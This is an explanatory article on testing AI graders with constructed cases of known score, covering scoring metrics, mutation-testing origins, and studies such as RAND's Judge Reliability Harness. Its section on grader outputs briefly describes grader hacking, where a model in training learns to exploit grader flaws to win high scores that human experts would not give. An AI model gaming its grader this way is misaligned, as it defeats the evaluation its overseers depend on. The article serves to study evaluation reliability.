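# Testing automated graders on constructed cases with known scores

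## What it means to test a grader with known answers

An automated grader is a program that gives a verdict or score to a piece of work, such as a student's essay, a chatbot's reply or code from an AI system. Many graders are large language models that follow a prompt and a rubric, a list of what earns marks. Researchers also call them judges or autograders. Like human markers, they make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how often it is wrong and whether it tends to be too generous or too harsh.

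One way to test a grader is to write or edit answers so that the tester knows the right score in advance. Each such answer is a constructed case, and the score it should receive is its known score. The tester runs the grader on a set of these cases and compares its scores with the known ones. The idea is older than language models. Exam boards slip pre-scored papers into the work of human markers, and software engineers plant faults in programs to check whether their tests catch them.

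### What a grader takes in and puts out

Some graders contain no language model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders. A code-based grader compares strings or runs a program's tests. It is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it marks good answers wrong when they do not match the pattern its author expected. A model-based grader can grade open-ended prose, but its scores can vary between runs and need calibration against human graders.

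Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow a survey by Li and colleagues in listing the inputs of a model-based grader: the criteria, the item or items to evaluate, and sometimes a reference answer. The output may be a pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a choice between two answers, and some graders add an explanation. A threshold can convert a score into a pass or fail, as in the model-based grader described in OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a tool that OpenAI is now retiring. That grader returns a number within a fixed range. The tool records a 0 for any reply that is not a number, so a formatting error can look like a low score. A choice between two answers carries less information than a score because it ranks the answers without showing whether either is good.

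Important decisions can depend on these outputs. Anthropic describes product teams that use graders to find out whether a change has made their system worse, or whether a newly released model is worth adopting. Graders also supply the reward in some kinds of training, where the grader scores a model's answers and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. A flaw in the grader does more harm there than in a one-off report, because the model can learn to exploit it. OpenAI calls this grader hacking, which shows up as high scores from the grader and low scores from human experts. Ofqual (2026), the exam regulator in England, does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark.

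One small grader will serve as the example from here on. It marks short written explanations from 0 to 10, and the question is why a loaf of bread rises. The rubric has five points worth two marks each:

- yeast feeds on sugars in the dough;
- the feeding yeast gives off carbon dioxide;
- kneading builds a stretchy network of gluten that holds the gas in;
- warmth speeds the yeast up;
- the heat of the oven sets the dough, so that the loaf keeps its shape.

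Suppose a tester writes an answer that makes all five points clearly, one sentence to each, and so deserves 10. Without the sentence about the oven, it deserves 8. Removing the other four sentences one at a time gives answers that deserve 6, 4, 2 and 0, the last containing only some harmless remarks about bread. These scores are easy to know because each point is either wholly there or wholly absent, whereas a student might half make a point and earn one mark for it.

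### Human labels or constructed cases

Testers usually check a grader on real material. For the bread grader, a tester might collect two hundred explanations from students, have teachers mark them, run the grader on the same explanations and measure how well the two sets of marks agree. Chehbouni and colleagues report that early studies of language models as graders relied mainly on such comparisons, usually correlations with the human scores in existing benchmarks. A great strength of this method is that the sample contains what students actually write, including borderline answers and odd phrasings.

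Getting people to score consistently takes a lot of their time. McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes how the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, does it. Raters study sample answers with their scores, practise, and then take a calibration test. A rater who fails it twice may not score during that shift, and those who pass must calibrate again at the start of every later shift. Few people who label data for a grader go through this much training and testing.

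Without that care, the labels themselves become doubtful. Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate the problem with SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries that many researchers use to validate graders. Its human annotators viewed five summaries at once and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies had language models score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none. A correlation between two such sets of scores is hard to interpret, whether high or low. Agreement among the humans doesn't prove the labels right either, since, as McClellan points out, two raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way. A sample of real work may also contain few or no examples of the case that matters. If only three of the two hundred students leave out the gluten and get everything else right, the sample can hardly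 show whether the grader notices.

Constructed cases address that last problem directly, because the tester can make as many answers without gluten as the test needs. They also need far less human scoring. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) compares two ways to validate a scoring method. The ordinary procedure requires reference texts, candidate outputs and human judgments, while the synthetic one requires only the reference texts. A language model damages each text to a set level, the scoring method scores the results, and the tester correlates those scores with the levels of damage. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing graders, uses two kinds of edits. Some rewrite a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should flip the grader's verdict. Others change only the layout, wording or length, and the verdict should not change.

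The smallest version of the method uses a single case. Anthropic recommends that every task in an evaluation come with a reference solution, a known good output that should pass all the graders. If the solution fails any of them, the task or the grader is broken. OpenAI suggests a slightly larger version, where experts rank a few answers from best to worst and the developer checks that the grader's scores fall in the same order.

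Constructed cases replace the work of scoring answers with the work of building and checking them. The checking is needed because a deleted sentence's point may still appear elsewhere in the text. Constructed cases also miss whatever their author did not think to build. The bread grader might correctly score an answer that lacks the gluten sentence but misjudge a student who writes that "the dough gets strong and the bubbles stay", which is perhaps worth one mark and perhaps two. Deleting sentences will not test how the grader handles wording like this. So a grader can pass either check and fail the other, and the rest of the subject is largely about how far to trust each one.

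### The basic measures

Suppose that two graders mark the six bread answers as follows.

| Points present | Known score | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the grader gives the known score. Both graders did this on two of the six answers, or 33%. The measure is strict because it treats a score that is off by one mark the same as a score that is off by nine.

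Mean absolute error is the average distance between a grader's scores and the known scores, whether the grader's scores are too high or too low. Grader A is off by 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 marks, and Grader B by 2, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Both sets of errors add up to 8, so both graders have a mean absolute error of 8/6, or about 1.33 marks.

The graders have identical results on these two measures, but the table shows that they make different kinds of errors. A gives weak answers too many marks. B does not tend to mark too high or too low overall, but it puts neighbouring answers in the wrong order. The average signed error shows this difference, as it is +1.33 marks for A and zero for B.

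Rank correlation looks only at order. Spearman's version, a common one, ranks the answers once by known score and once by given score, and takes the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each answer. With $n$ answers and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Grader A gets 1 because it keeps the answers in the right order, even though its scores are too high. Grader B swaps the top two answers and the bottom two, so four answers are each one place out, and $\rho = 1 - 24/210$, or about 0.89. Grader A may be good enough for a user who only wants to know which of several systems writes the best explanations, but a teacher who has to report marks should not rely on it, because the marks would be too high.

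Sensitivity and specificity require a cutoff between good and bad answers. Suppose the pass mark is 6. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the grader passes, and both graders pass all three. Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that the grader fails. Grader B fails all three, but Grader A gives 6 marks to an answer worth 4, so its specificity is two out of three. With only three answers in each group, one different result changes the figure by a third. When the grader is looking for a defect, such as a missing point, "sensitivity" becomes confusing, and "detection rate" is a clearer term for the share of defective answers in which the grader catches the defect.

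Sensitivity and specificity are reported separately because good and bad answers are rarely equally common. If 95 answers in a hundred deserve to pass, a grader that passes everything agrees with the right verdict 95% of the time, but its specificity is zero. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on visibility in AI search, recommends that when a language model does the scoring, researchers report agreement, sensitivity, specificity and the patterns of disagreement, not just one overall correlation.

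### Where the method comes from

Exam boards worked out much of this for human markers. McClellan explains that at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), content experts choose clear examples of each score level, and at least two of them verify each score independently. ETS then mixes these "validity responses" into the live scoring and makes them as hard as possible to distinguish from other responses, in order to observe how raters normally score. English boards do the same and call it seeding. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), senior examiners agree the marks for these responses before marking starts, and a board may pause and retrain an examiner whose mark is very different from the agreed one.

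Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed about 11.8 million seed items from four exam boards. Seeds typically made up about 5% of what an examiner marked. For physics in 2015, their counts come to about 2.19 million marks on seeds, of which 94.7% matched the agreed mark exactly, with almost no lean towards severity or leniency. However, most physics questions carry six marks or fewer, and agreement drops as the maximum mark rises. Rhead and colleagues also warn that a seed on which everyone agrees may just be a blank answer.

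Exam seeds, unlike constructed cases, are real student answers, and their "known" marks are the considered opinion of senior examiners. McClellan adds that validity sets tend to be small and leave out borderline answers, because experts choose answers that are clear. Constructed cases share that weakness, but their scores rest on a deliberate change to the text, which is a firmer basis than opinion.

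The idea of making a deliberate change comes from software testing. In the 1970s Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward developed mutation testing, a way to judge whether a set of tests is good. *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations* (Baldwin and Sayward, 1979) defines a mutant as a copy of a program with one small, carefully defined change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, a constant raised by one, or a missing statement. The paper lists 23 kinds of change that imitate the slips a good programmer might make in Fortran. The tests are adequate if, for every mutant, at least one test makes it crash or give a different result from the original. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can expose them and the tester has to set them aside.

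In grading, the full answer corresponds to the program, the damaged answers to the mutants, and the grader to the tests. A grader that gives the same score to the full answer and to the version without gluten has failed to detect a mutant. The analogy also assumes that tests that expose all the small planted changes will expose larger errors too, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) call the coupling effect in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. They had some support for it, since their system was sure to expose 20 of 25 known errors in eleven programs even when an expert tried to get the faulty programs past it. That result doesn't show whether small deletions represent the mistakes of students and language models equally well.

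Software testing's other contribution is a method for cases where nobody knows the right answer. A test oracle is an easy, mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct, and many programs don't have one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that a route is the shortest may be impractical. But if every link runs both ways, swapping the start and the finish must leave the distance unchanged, and the distances from the start to any stop on the route and from that stop to the finish must add up to the total. If either relation fails, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true distance.

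Graders should obey relations of the same kind. A paraphrase of a student's explanation should get the same mark as the original, whatever the correct mark is. An item edited in this way is called an invariance case. Removing a correct point should never raise the score. These tests take very little work because they can use any real answer without a label. But passing them doesn't show that a grader is accurate, since a grader that gives every answer a 7 will always pass both.

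## How test cases with known scores are built

Most constructed cases begin as a good answer. The following one makes all five of the bread grader's rubric points and deserves 10:

> Yeast feeds on the sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. It works faster at 30 °C than at 10 °C. Kneading builds a stretchy network of gluten, which traps the gas. In the oven, the heat sets the dough, so the loaf keeps its shape.

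A tester can damage this answer by a fixed rule or ask a language model to damage it. A model can also write a new answer to fit a chosen score. The methods differ in how natural the answers sound and how sure the tester can be of their scores.

### Edits by rule

A program can make a rule-based edit without understanding the text. It can delete a sentence, as before, which takes off two marks. Changing 30 °C to 3 °C makes the fourth sentence false, which also takes off two marks. A reversed claim, such as "it takes in carbon dioxide", loses two marks as well. The tester can be almost as sure of these scores as of the rubric itself.

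Small details of the edits still matter. Changing 30 °C to 35 °C loses no points, because the sentence is still true. Deleting the first sentence leaves "it" in "As it feeds" with nothing to refer to, although a generous reader could still work out that something in the dough is feeding. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by writing the original so that each sentence makes sense alone.

The damaged answers all deserve 8, but some kinds of damage may be harder for a grader to spot than others. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, cites work by Fox and colleagues in which graders of AI-written clinical notes noticed added or altered content but did hardly better than chance on omissions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, compared seven graders and found that those best at spotting made-up facts tended to be the worst at spotting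 missing qualifications (rank correlation −0.86). So a suite made only of deletions could favour a different grader from one made only of false statements.

Rules can also change a solution's reasoning and its final answer separately, since a grader might confuse the two. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) starts from 720 worked maths solutions with correct answers and makes four damaged copies of each. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct final answer back on a new line. Another replaces only the final answer. If a grader rejects a solution whose final answer is still correct, something in the reasoning must have caused the rejection. However, the deletion leaves an abrupt jump, which may have caused the rejection instead of the missing steps.

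### Damage written by a language model

A language model can remove a point from an answer without making the edit noticeable. The tester gives it the full answer and an instruction such as "Rewrite this so that it no longer explains how the dough holds the gas, and change nothing else." The model might replace the sentence about gluten with "Kneading makes the dough smooth and easy to shape", which is true, reads naturally and earns no marks. But it might also accidentally drop a second point, or leave a hint of the one it was supposed to remove, so the tester has to check that the text deserves the intended score.

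Li and colleagues built a test set of 2,092 answer pairs from exam and quiz questions with known answers. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a few sentences, then wrote a flawed counterpart with one planted error, which could be an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. A separate GPT-4o call rated how subtle the error was out of 5. If the rating was below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. About a fifth of the pairs still fell short of 4.

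Even with this filter, the set was too easy, because most graders scored above 90% on most kinds of error. Keeping only the items that some grader got wrong left 245, but this selection is circular, since the graders' own mistakes decide what the test contains. Li and colleagues therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, make 139 harder pairs without using any grader's results.

### Answers written to a target score

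To get a bread answer worth 5 marks, the tester could have a model write one that makes two points fully and a third only halfway. This lets the tester cover the middle of the scale, where much real student work falls, with scores that deleting whole sentences can't produce.

*Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (Šindelář, Prášil et al., 2026) used this method to produce training material for graders, and it would work equally well for test cases. The researchers gave a model separate instructions for full, partial and no credit. A partial-credit answer had to contain a plausible misreading or leave out something necessary, while a no-credit answer could also evade the question. They told the model to write like a high school student under time pressure, with occasional typos. A second call to a model then discarded answers that had not followed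 the instructions. *SWIM* (2026), which simulates student writing, puts the rubric's full description of each level into the prompt so that the model can aim for particular scores, such as 3 out of 6 for content and 3 out of 6 for organisation.

The *Judge Reliability Harness*, which comes from the research organisation RAND, automates the process for any numerical scale. It works as follows:

1. The harness keeps track of which score levels it still has to fill for each source answer, and picks one as the target.
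2. A generating model sees sample answers from that level and writes a new one.
3. A validator model scores the new answer.
4. If the score misses the target, the harness tries again at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. It stops at a maximum that the user sets.

The harness can also measure how similar a new answer is to the existing ones and drop near-copies.

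With this method, the known score depends on the writing and validating models applying the rubric the same way, rather than on a visible edit. In the sample configuration for essays in RAND's *User Guide*, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, does both jobs. This is a weak check because a model that misapplies a level when writing will probably make the same mistake when scoring. For the published experiments, RAND used Gemini 3 Pro as the validator and switched to GPT-4o mini only when Gemini's safety filters interfered.

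### Edits to the record of an agent

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in steps, such as searching for information, reading the results and acting on them. Its record lists every step. Suppose an agent opens a baking website and cites it when explaining why bread rises, and the grader's rubric requires the agent to have opened every source it cites. If the tester deletes the step in which the agent opened the page, the record no longer meets the rubric, even though the explanation is unchanged.

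Ghafouri used rules to make faulty copies of correct runs in a test version of a hospital record system. Two agents attempted 315 tasks, such as looking up a lab result or ordering a drug. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program that checks each step, and added some scripted runs where few had passed. This produced 193 correct originals and 416 copies with one fault each, such as a dose ten times too high, an action on the wrong patient, or a missing lab check before an order.

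Editing one step of a record can make a later step inconsistent. If an edit changes a dose that the final answer also mentions, Ghafouri changes it there too. If an edit makes a data request name a different patient, Ghafouri sends the new request to a fresh copy of the system and inserts the actual reply. Otherwise, a grader could catch the fault just by noticing that the record contradicts itself.

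The *Judge Reliability Harness* has language models do the editing. RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide* describes four roles:

- The planner reads the rubric and the agent's messages, and lists which messages to change and in what order.
- The editor rewrites those messages one at a time, with the plan and the earlier edits in view.
- The summariser keeps a short, up-to-date account of the conversation for the planner and the editor.
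- The verifier, which is optional, checks whether the finished record really breaks the rubric.

The same chain can also produce records that satisfy the rubric. A grader should pass these, so they show whether it is too strict.

RAND's human reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 degraded records, but in only 2 of the 16 improved ones. RAND mainly attributes this to the safety training of GPT-4o, the editing model, which made it less likely to write the bad behaviour that the test needed. The comparison may also be slightly uneven, because the harness can leave a record unchanged when it already satisfies the rubric. Anyone who tests graders on harmful behaviour should expect to spend time repairing the degraded records by hand. The reviewers accepted the generated items for the other three benchmarks without edits.

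### Cases whose score must not move

To build invariance cases for the bread answer, the tester can reword the sentences, add blank lines between them or misspell "stretchy". RAND's *Reliability Tests* lists three layout edits (extra blank lines, extra spaces inside sentences, and indented lines), a paraphrase, and longer and shorter versions that must keep the same facts.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the rubric. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that messy formatting shouldn't affect a score for factual accuracy but may well affect a score for professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and can raise a score for coverage. When they applied seven of the harness's standard edits to five graders, a panel of model calls judged that only 25 of the 35 combinations suited the grader's purpose. In their own system, an agent reads the grader's instructions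 and then devises edits to fit them.

Changing the length of a text without changing its meaning is particularly difficult. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked a model to pad scientific claims with filler and had three people check whether the meaning had changed. The model kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which look empty but assert something new. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded claims, a majority of the annotators saw a change in how much was claimed. Rewriting the prompt three times did not solve the problem, but a simple program that rejected any padding containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the figure to 10.9%.

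The annotators in Chen and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly about changes of format, tone and word order, but they disagreed so often about whether added detail changes a claim that the researchers dropped both length edits. So when a longer version of an answer gets a higher score, the tester should read it for changed claims before concluding that the grader is biased towards length.

### Why a suite needs both kinds

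Chen and colleagues describe a grader that changes its verdict after any edit. It would get a perfect result on cases whose score must change, but it would be as useless as a grader that gives every answer a 7. To expose both graders, a test suite needs cases whose score must change and cases whose score must stay the same.

Real graders can fail to change their verdict when they should. Chen and colleagues tested seven graders, mostly small or low-cost models, on edits that made a scientific claim broader or more confident than its evidence allowed. Human annotators had confirmed that each edit did this. When an edit should have made no difference, the graders kept their verdict 94.5% of the time, so all seven would have looked excellent if tested only on these invariance cases. When an edit should have changed the verdict, they changed it only 31.9% of the time. The best of them, Claude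 Haiku 4.5, did so 56.1% of the time.

Ghafouri's results show the opposite problem. When six graders saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty, and about the same share of the faulty ones. With only faulty runs in the test, this would have looked like a detection rate of over 50%. Ghafouri avoids the mistake by pairing each faulty copy with its original and subtracting:

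$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty copy}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{original}).$$

For faults that left the final answer unchanged, the graders given only that answer had a $\Delta$ of −0.01. $\Delta$ had to be near zero because their input was the same for both versions. When they were given the whole record, $\Delta$ rose to at least 0.80 and they flagged no more than 8% of the correct runs. A tester should therefore also check that each edit changes something in the grader's input.

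A grader that marks answers about bread needs to be tested on both a full answer and the same answer with gluten left out. A score of 8 for the answer without gluten can match the known score exactly, but if the full answer also gets 8, the grader didn't deduct any marks for the omission.

### What the Judge Reliability Harness found

RAND ran the *Judge Reliability Harness* on four graders, all now older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. One of the four benchmarks contains student essays with scores from 1 to 6, two contain chatbot replies that the grader must judge as safe or unsafe, and the last contains records of agents that received harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet for the agent records because Sonnet's written reasoning often didn't match the score it gave.

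The table gives the share of items on which a grader's score matched the expected one, averaged over the four graders.

| Test | Essays | Safety set 1 | Safety set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited items, scored repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Extra blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indented lines | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
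| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not run | 72.5% |
| Meaning reversed | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Written to a target score | 68.0% | not run | not run |

RAND concludes that changes in layout disrupt graders more than changes in wording do. The essay results support this less strongly than they appear to. According to RAND's *User Guide*, the expected score for an essay is the one a human marker gave it. Graders matched that score on as few as 35% of essays after blank lines were added, but they matched it on only 37.5% of unedited essays. The low figures therefore reflect both the effect of layout and the graders' ordinary disagreement with human markers.

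The first safety set gives better evidence, because the match fell from 68% on unedited replies to between 50% and 62% after the layout edits. In the second safety set, layout made less difference than paraphrasing. Most tests used about ten items, so a single item could move a grader's result by about ten points. The workshop abstract of the *Judge Reliability Harness* makes the more cautious claim that superficial changes can cause failures, which seems right.

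Replies rewritten to reverse their meaning should have flipped the verdict, but on the second safety set the graders gave the expected verdict only half the time, which is no better than chance. Either the graders missed obvious reversals or some of the rewrites had not really reversed the meaning.

On the agent records, three of the graders each caught 14 of the 16 degraded records, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed 4 of the 16 good records, and the other graders failed one each. No grader was best on all four benchmarks, but Llama 4 Maverick came first or nearly first on each, at about a twentieth of Claude's cost per point of accuracy, so the most expensive grader is not necessarily the best choice.

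### MAWILE and the repeated baseline

To measure how an edit affects a grader, the tester has to compare the grader's scores on the edited version with its own scores on the original. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that first runs the grader several times on each unedited item. The average score, or the most common verdict, becomes the baseline, and the spread shows how much the grader's results vary without any edit. The tool then runs the grader on the edited versions. In one trial, a grader changed its score on 4.0% of repeat runs, but on 15.9% of runs after the tool had only reordered the rubric's criteria. The difference is a fair estimate of the reordering's effect.

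Each edit in MAWILE is an "operator" with a predefined expected effect on the score. Sixteen of the built-in operators should leave the score unchanged, and seven should lower it. An operator also specifies which items it suits and how to check the result. For example, the tool does not try to lower a score that is already at the bottom of the scale. A planning model proposes a set of operators for each grader, and the user can change the set. In the same trial, the planner left out changes of length because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher score. Some operators edit the grader's prompt or rubric instead of the answer. For the bread grader, such an operator could list the oven point first.

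Hassell and colleagues tested three graders on three datasets. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 96% to 98% of the original solutions correctly but caught only 41% to 68% of the planted degradations. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, judged about 90% of the originals correctly and caught only about 10% of the degradations. High accuracy on original solutions evidently doesn't guarantee that a grader will notice when a good solution gets worse.

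These figures may somewhat understate how well the graders did. The graders answered yes or no to whether a solution was correct, and a degradation counted as caught only if the answer changed to no. An edit that made a solution worse but not wrong would therefore count as a miss, even though the grader was right to pass it. A validator model screened the edits, but it checked for the intended damage, which doesn't guarantee that the edited solution was incorrect.

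### How much depends on the model that writes the damage

Hassell and colleagues also ran the whole experiment twice with the same operators, once with Qwen 3.8 Max writing the edits and once with Kimi K3. The table shows the share of degradations each grader caught on the two datasets where they measured this.

| Dataset | Grader | Damage by Qwen 3.8 Max | Damage by Kimi K3 | Difference (points) |
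|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | 65.4% | +2.5 |
| Conversations | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4% | 68.9% | +3.5 |
| Conversations | Gemma 3 4B | 47.4% | 53.0% | +5.6 |
| Maths | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.1% | 54.9% | +13.8 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.6% | 67.6% | +19.0 |
| Maths | Gemma 3 4B | 10.0% | 9.2% | −0.8 |

The average absolute difference is 7.5 points, but the average obscures the cases that matter most. A company requiring a grader to catch at least 60% of bad maths solutions would accept DeepSeek-V4-Flash after one test and reject it after the other, even though the grader, the problems and the types of damage were the same. The table doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. Kimi K3 may have written cruder errors that were easier to spot, or Qwen may have written more edits that were too slight to make a solution wrong.

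A detection rate depends on both the grader and the model that made the damaging edits. Anyone who quotes a rate should name that model and the types of edit, and ideally repeat the test with a second model and report both results. Rates from different test suites are a poor basis for concluding that one grader is better than another.

Comparisons between graders within a suite are safer. The three graders ranked in the same order on both datasets, whichever model inserted the errors. Li and colleagues also changed the model that wrote their flawed answers. Detection rates depended on the model, but the rankings of the seven graders stayed similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.84 for invented facts, reversed logic and exaggerated claims. Invariance results vary even less. In Hassell and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmless edits that changed a grader's verdict differed by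 only half a percentage point on average between the two models that wrote the edits.

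## Checking that the known score is right

If a constructed case has the wrong known score, the test penalizes graders that score it correctly and may reward graders that don't. Suppose a tester asks a language model to remove the gluten point from the bread answer, and the model accidentally leaves it in. The answer still deserves 10, but the tester expects 8, so a grader that correctly gives 10 loses credit.

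### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is a mechanical way to tell whether a program's output is correct. The difficulty of getting one is called the test oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues survey in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. To judge whether "false" is the correct output for 1900, the tester has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody has worked out the right answers in advance, and checking every output by hand takes a lot of time. Testers therefore often settle for a partial oracle, which can judge only some outputs.

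People who build constructed cases also have to check that each case's known score is right. If a program made the case by deleting a sentence, such as the one about gluten, a second program can repeat the deletion on the original and check that the result matches the stored text exactly. This check isn't possible when a model has written a wrong answer from scratch. Someone has to read the answer to find out, for example, whether three words are the complete answer or the start of one that was cut off.

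Comparing strings confirms that an edit changed the answer, but not that the edit should lower the score. For example, the harmless change from 30 °C to 35 °C would pass the comparison. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) applies five editing rules to answers in four languages and treats the original as the better version, which is valid only if the edit makes the answer worse. One rule removes capitalised and other name-like words. Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so the rule could leave those answers unchanged unless it finds names in some other way. A string comparison would detect an unchanged answer, but not whether the rule that shuffles sentences had made an answer worse, since a shuffled bread answer could still make all five points.

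### A language gap that wasn't real

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how faulty test items produced a convincing but false result. Ballı compared graders in Turkish and English. Each item paired a factual answer with a wrong one, and the grader had to choose between them. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, HaluEval, while a language model wrote each Turkish pair from a short encyclopedia passage.

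On the first 50 Turkish pairs, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written, the grader GLM-5.2 had an accuracy of 0.54. With 500 pairs the figure was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.68. In English it was 0.96, so GLM seemed to do 32 points worse in Turkish. Two other graders scored 0.99 and 0.85 on the Turkish pairs, in line with how well each model knew Turkish. (Ballı calls the measure selection accuracy, but the method section defines "selection" as how often a grader makes the same choice when the labels A and B become 1 and 2. On either reading, guessing would give about 0.5.)

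Ballı then looked for an explanation. GLM broke Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other graders did, so the way it split text did not seem to be the cause. From its developer's reports, it appeared to have seen little Turkish in training. Next, Ballı had Gemini 3.5 Flash write a new set of Turkish pairs. GLM scored 1.00 on these, compared with 0.61 on a set of 200 from DeepSeek, so the cause now seemed to be an interaction between the model that wrote the answers and the model that graded them. DeepSeek's wrong answers also averaged about two words, while Gemini's averaged about 45. Ballı's explanation for this effect was that very short answers give a grader little information, which should hurt the weakest grader most.

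Finally, Ballı read the raw answers and found that none of DeepSeek's wrong answers was usable. About 81% broke off after an opening such as "Of course", 12% repeated the factual answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. When the two answers were identical, a grader had no basis for choosing between them.

The cause was a five-token limit on output (tokens are words or pieces of words) in the code that handled both the grading and DeepSeek's writing. Five tokens are enough for a grader to reply "A" or "B", but the limit cuts off a written answer almost immediately. Gemini's answers went through separate code without this limit. Ballı raised the limit for writing to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out conversational openings. The share of usable wrong answers then rose from zero to 98.8%, GLM's accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00 (measured on 80 pairs), and the language gap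 disappeared.

Testing more pairs could not have exposed the fault, because every new pair had it too. Ballı argues that checks on graders' overall results inherently cannot find faults in the items. That seems slightly too strong, because the switch to Gemini showed that DeepSeek's answers differed somehow, and the comparison of lengths came close to showing how. But both results also fitted a more interesting explanation, which was ruled out only by reading the answers.

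The fault also distorted the measurement of a real bias. Ballı showed each grader the same factual answer in two forms, plain and with a Markdown bullet in front, and counted how often the grader chose the bulleted form.

| Grader | English, 1–2 words | Turkish, 1–2 words | Turkish, 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
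| GLM-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek preferred plain text for short answers and bullets for long ones. The truncated Turkish answers happened to be about as short as the English ones, so Ballı had at first concluded that the graders' preferences hardly depended on language. The long answers came from Gemini's set, so length may not be the only cause of the difference. The overall figures did not show that one bias existed only because of the faulty items and that the other was real but distorted.

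As a control, Ballı planted a similar fault in rule-based items. A program was supposed to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but Ballı made it skip some at random, and it skipped 20. A string comparison correctly sorted all 50 into changed and unchanged, so no person or model had to read them. This was bound to work, since a skipped sentence is identical to its original. The control shows that the check takes little effort, but it doesn't show that every changed sentence was false.

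### How many items to read

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for every combination of writing model, language and prompt, before calculating any results. The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a share $p$ of the items is faulty and the tester reads $n$ of them at random. The chance that all $n$ are sound is $(1-p)^n$. To see at least one faulty item with confidence $C$, the tester needs this chance to be no more than $1-C$:

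$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If 30% of the items are faulty and the tester wants a 99% chance of reading at least one faulty item, the number of items read, $n$, must be at least $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.7 \approx 12.9$, so 13 items are enough. If faults are rarer, the tester must read many more items.

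| Share of items with a fault | Items to read for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |

Checking twenty items will therefore almost certainly expose a badly broken process, but if only 5% of all items are faulty, there is a 36% chance that all twenty look fine. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every faulty item. If 30% of items are faulty, a reader who notices only half of the faulty ones needs to check 29 items rather than 13. This matters when a model writes the damaged answers, because a leftover hint of the gluten point is much easier to miss than an answer that stops after two words.

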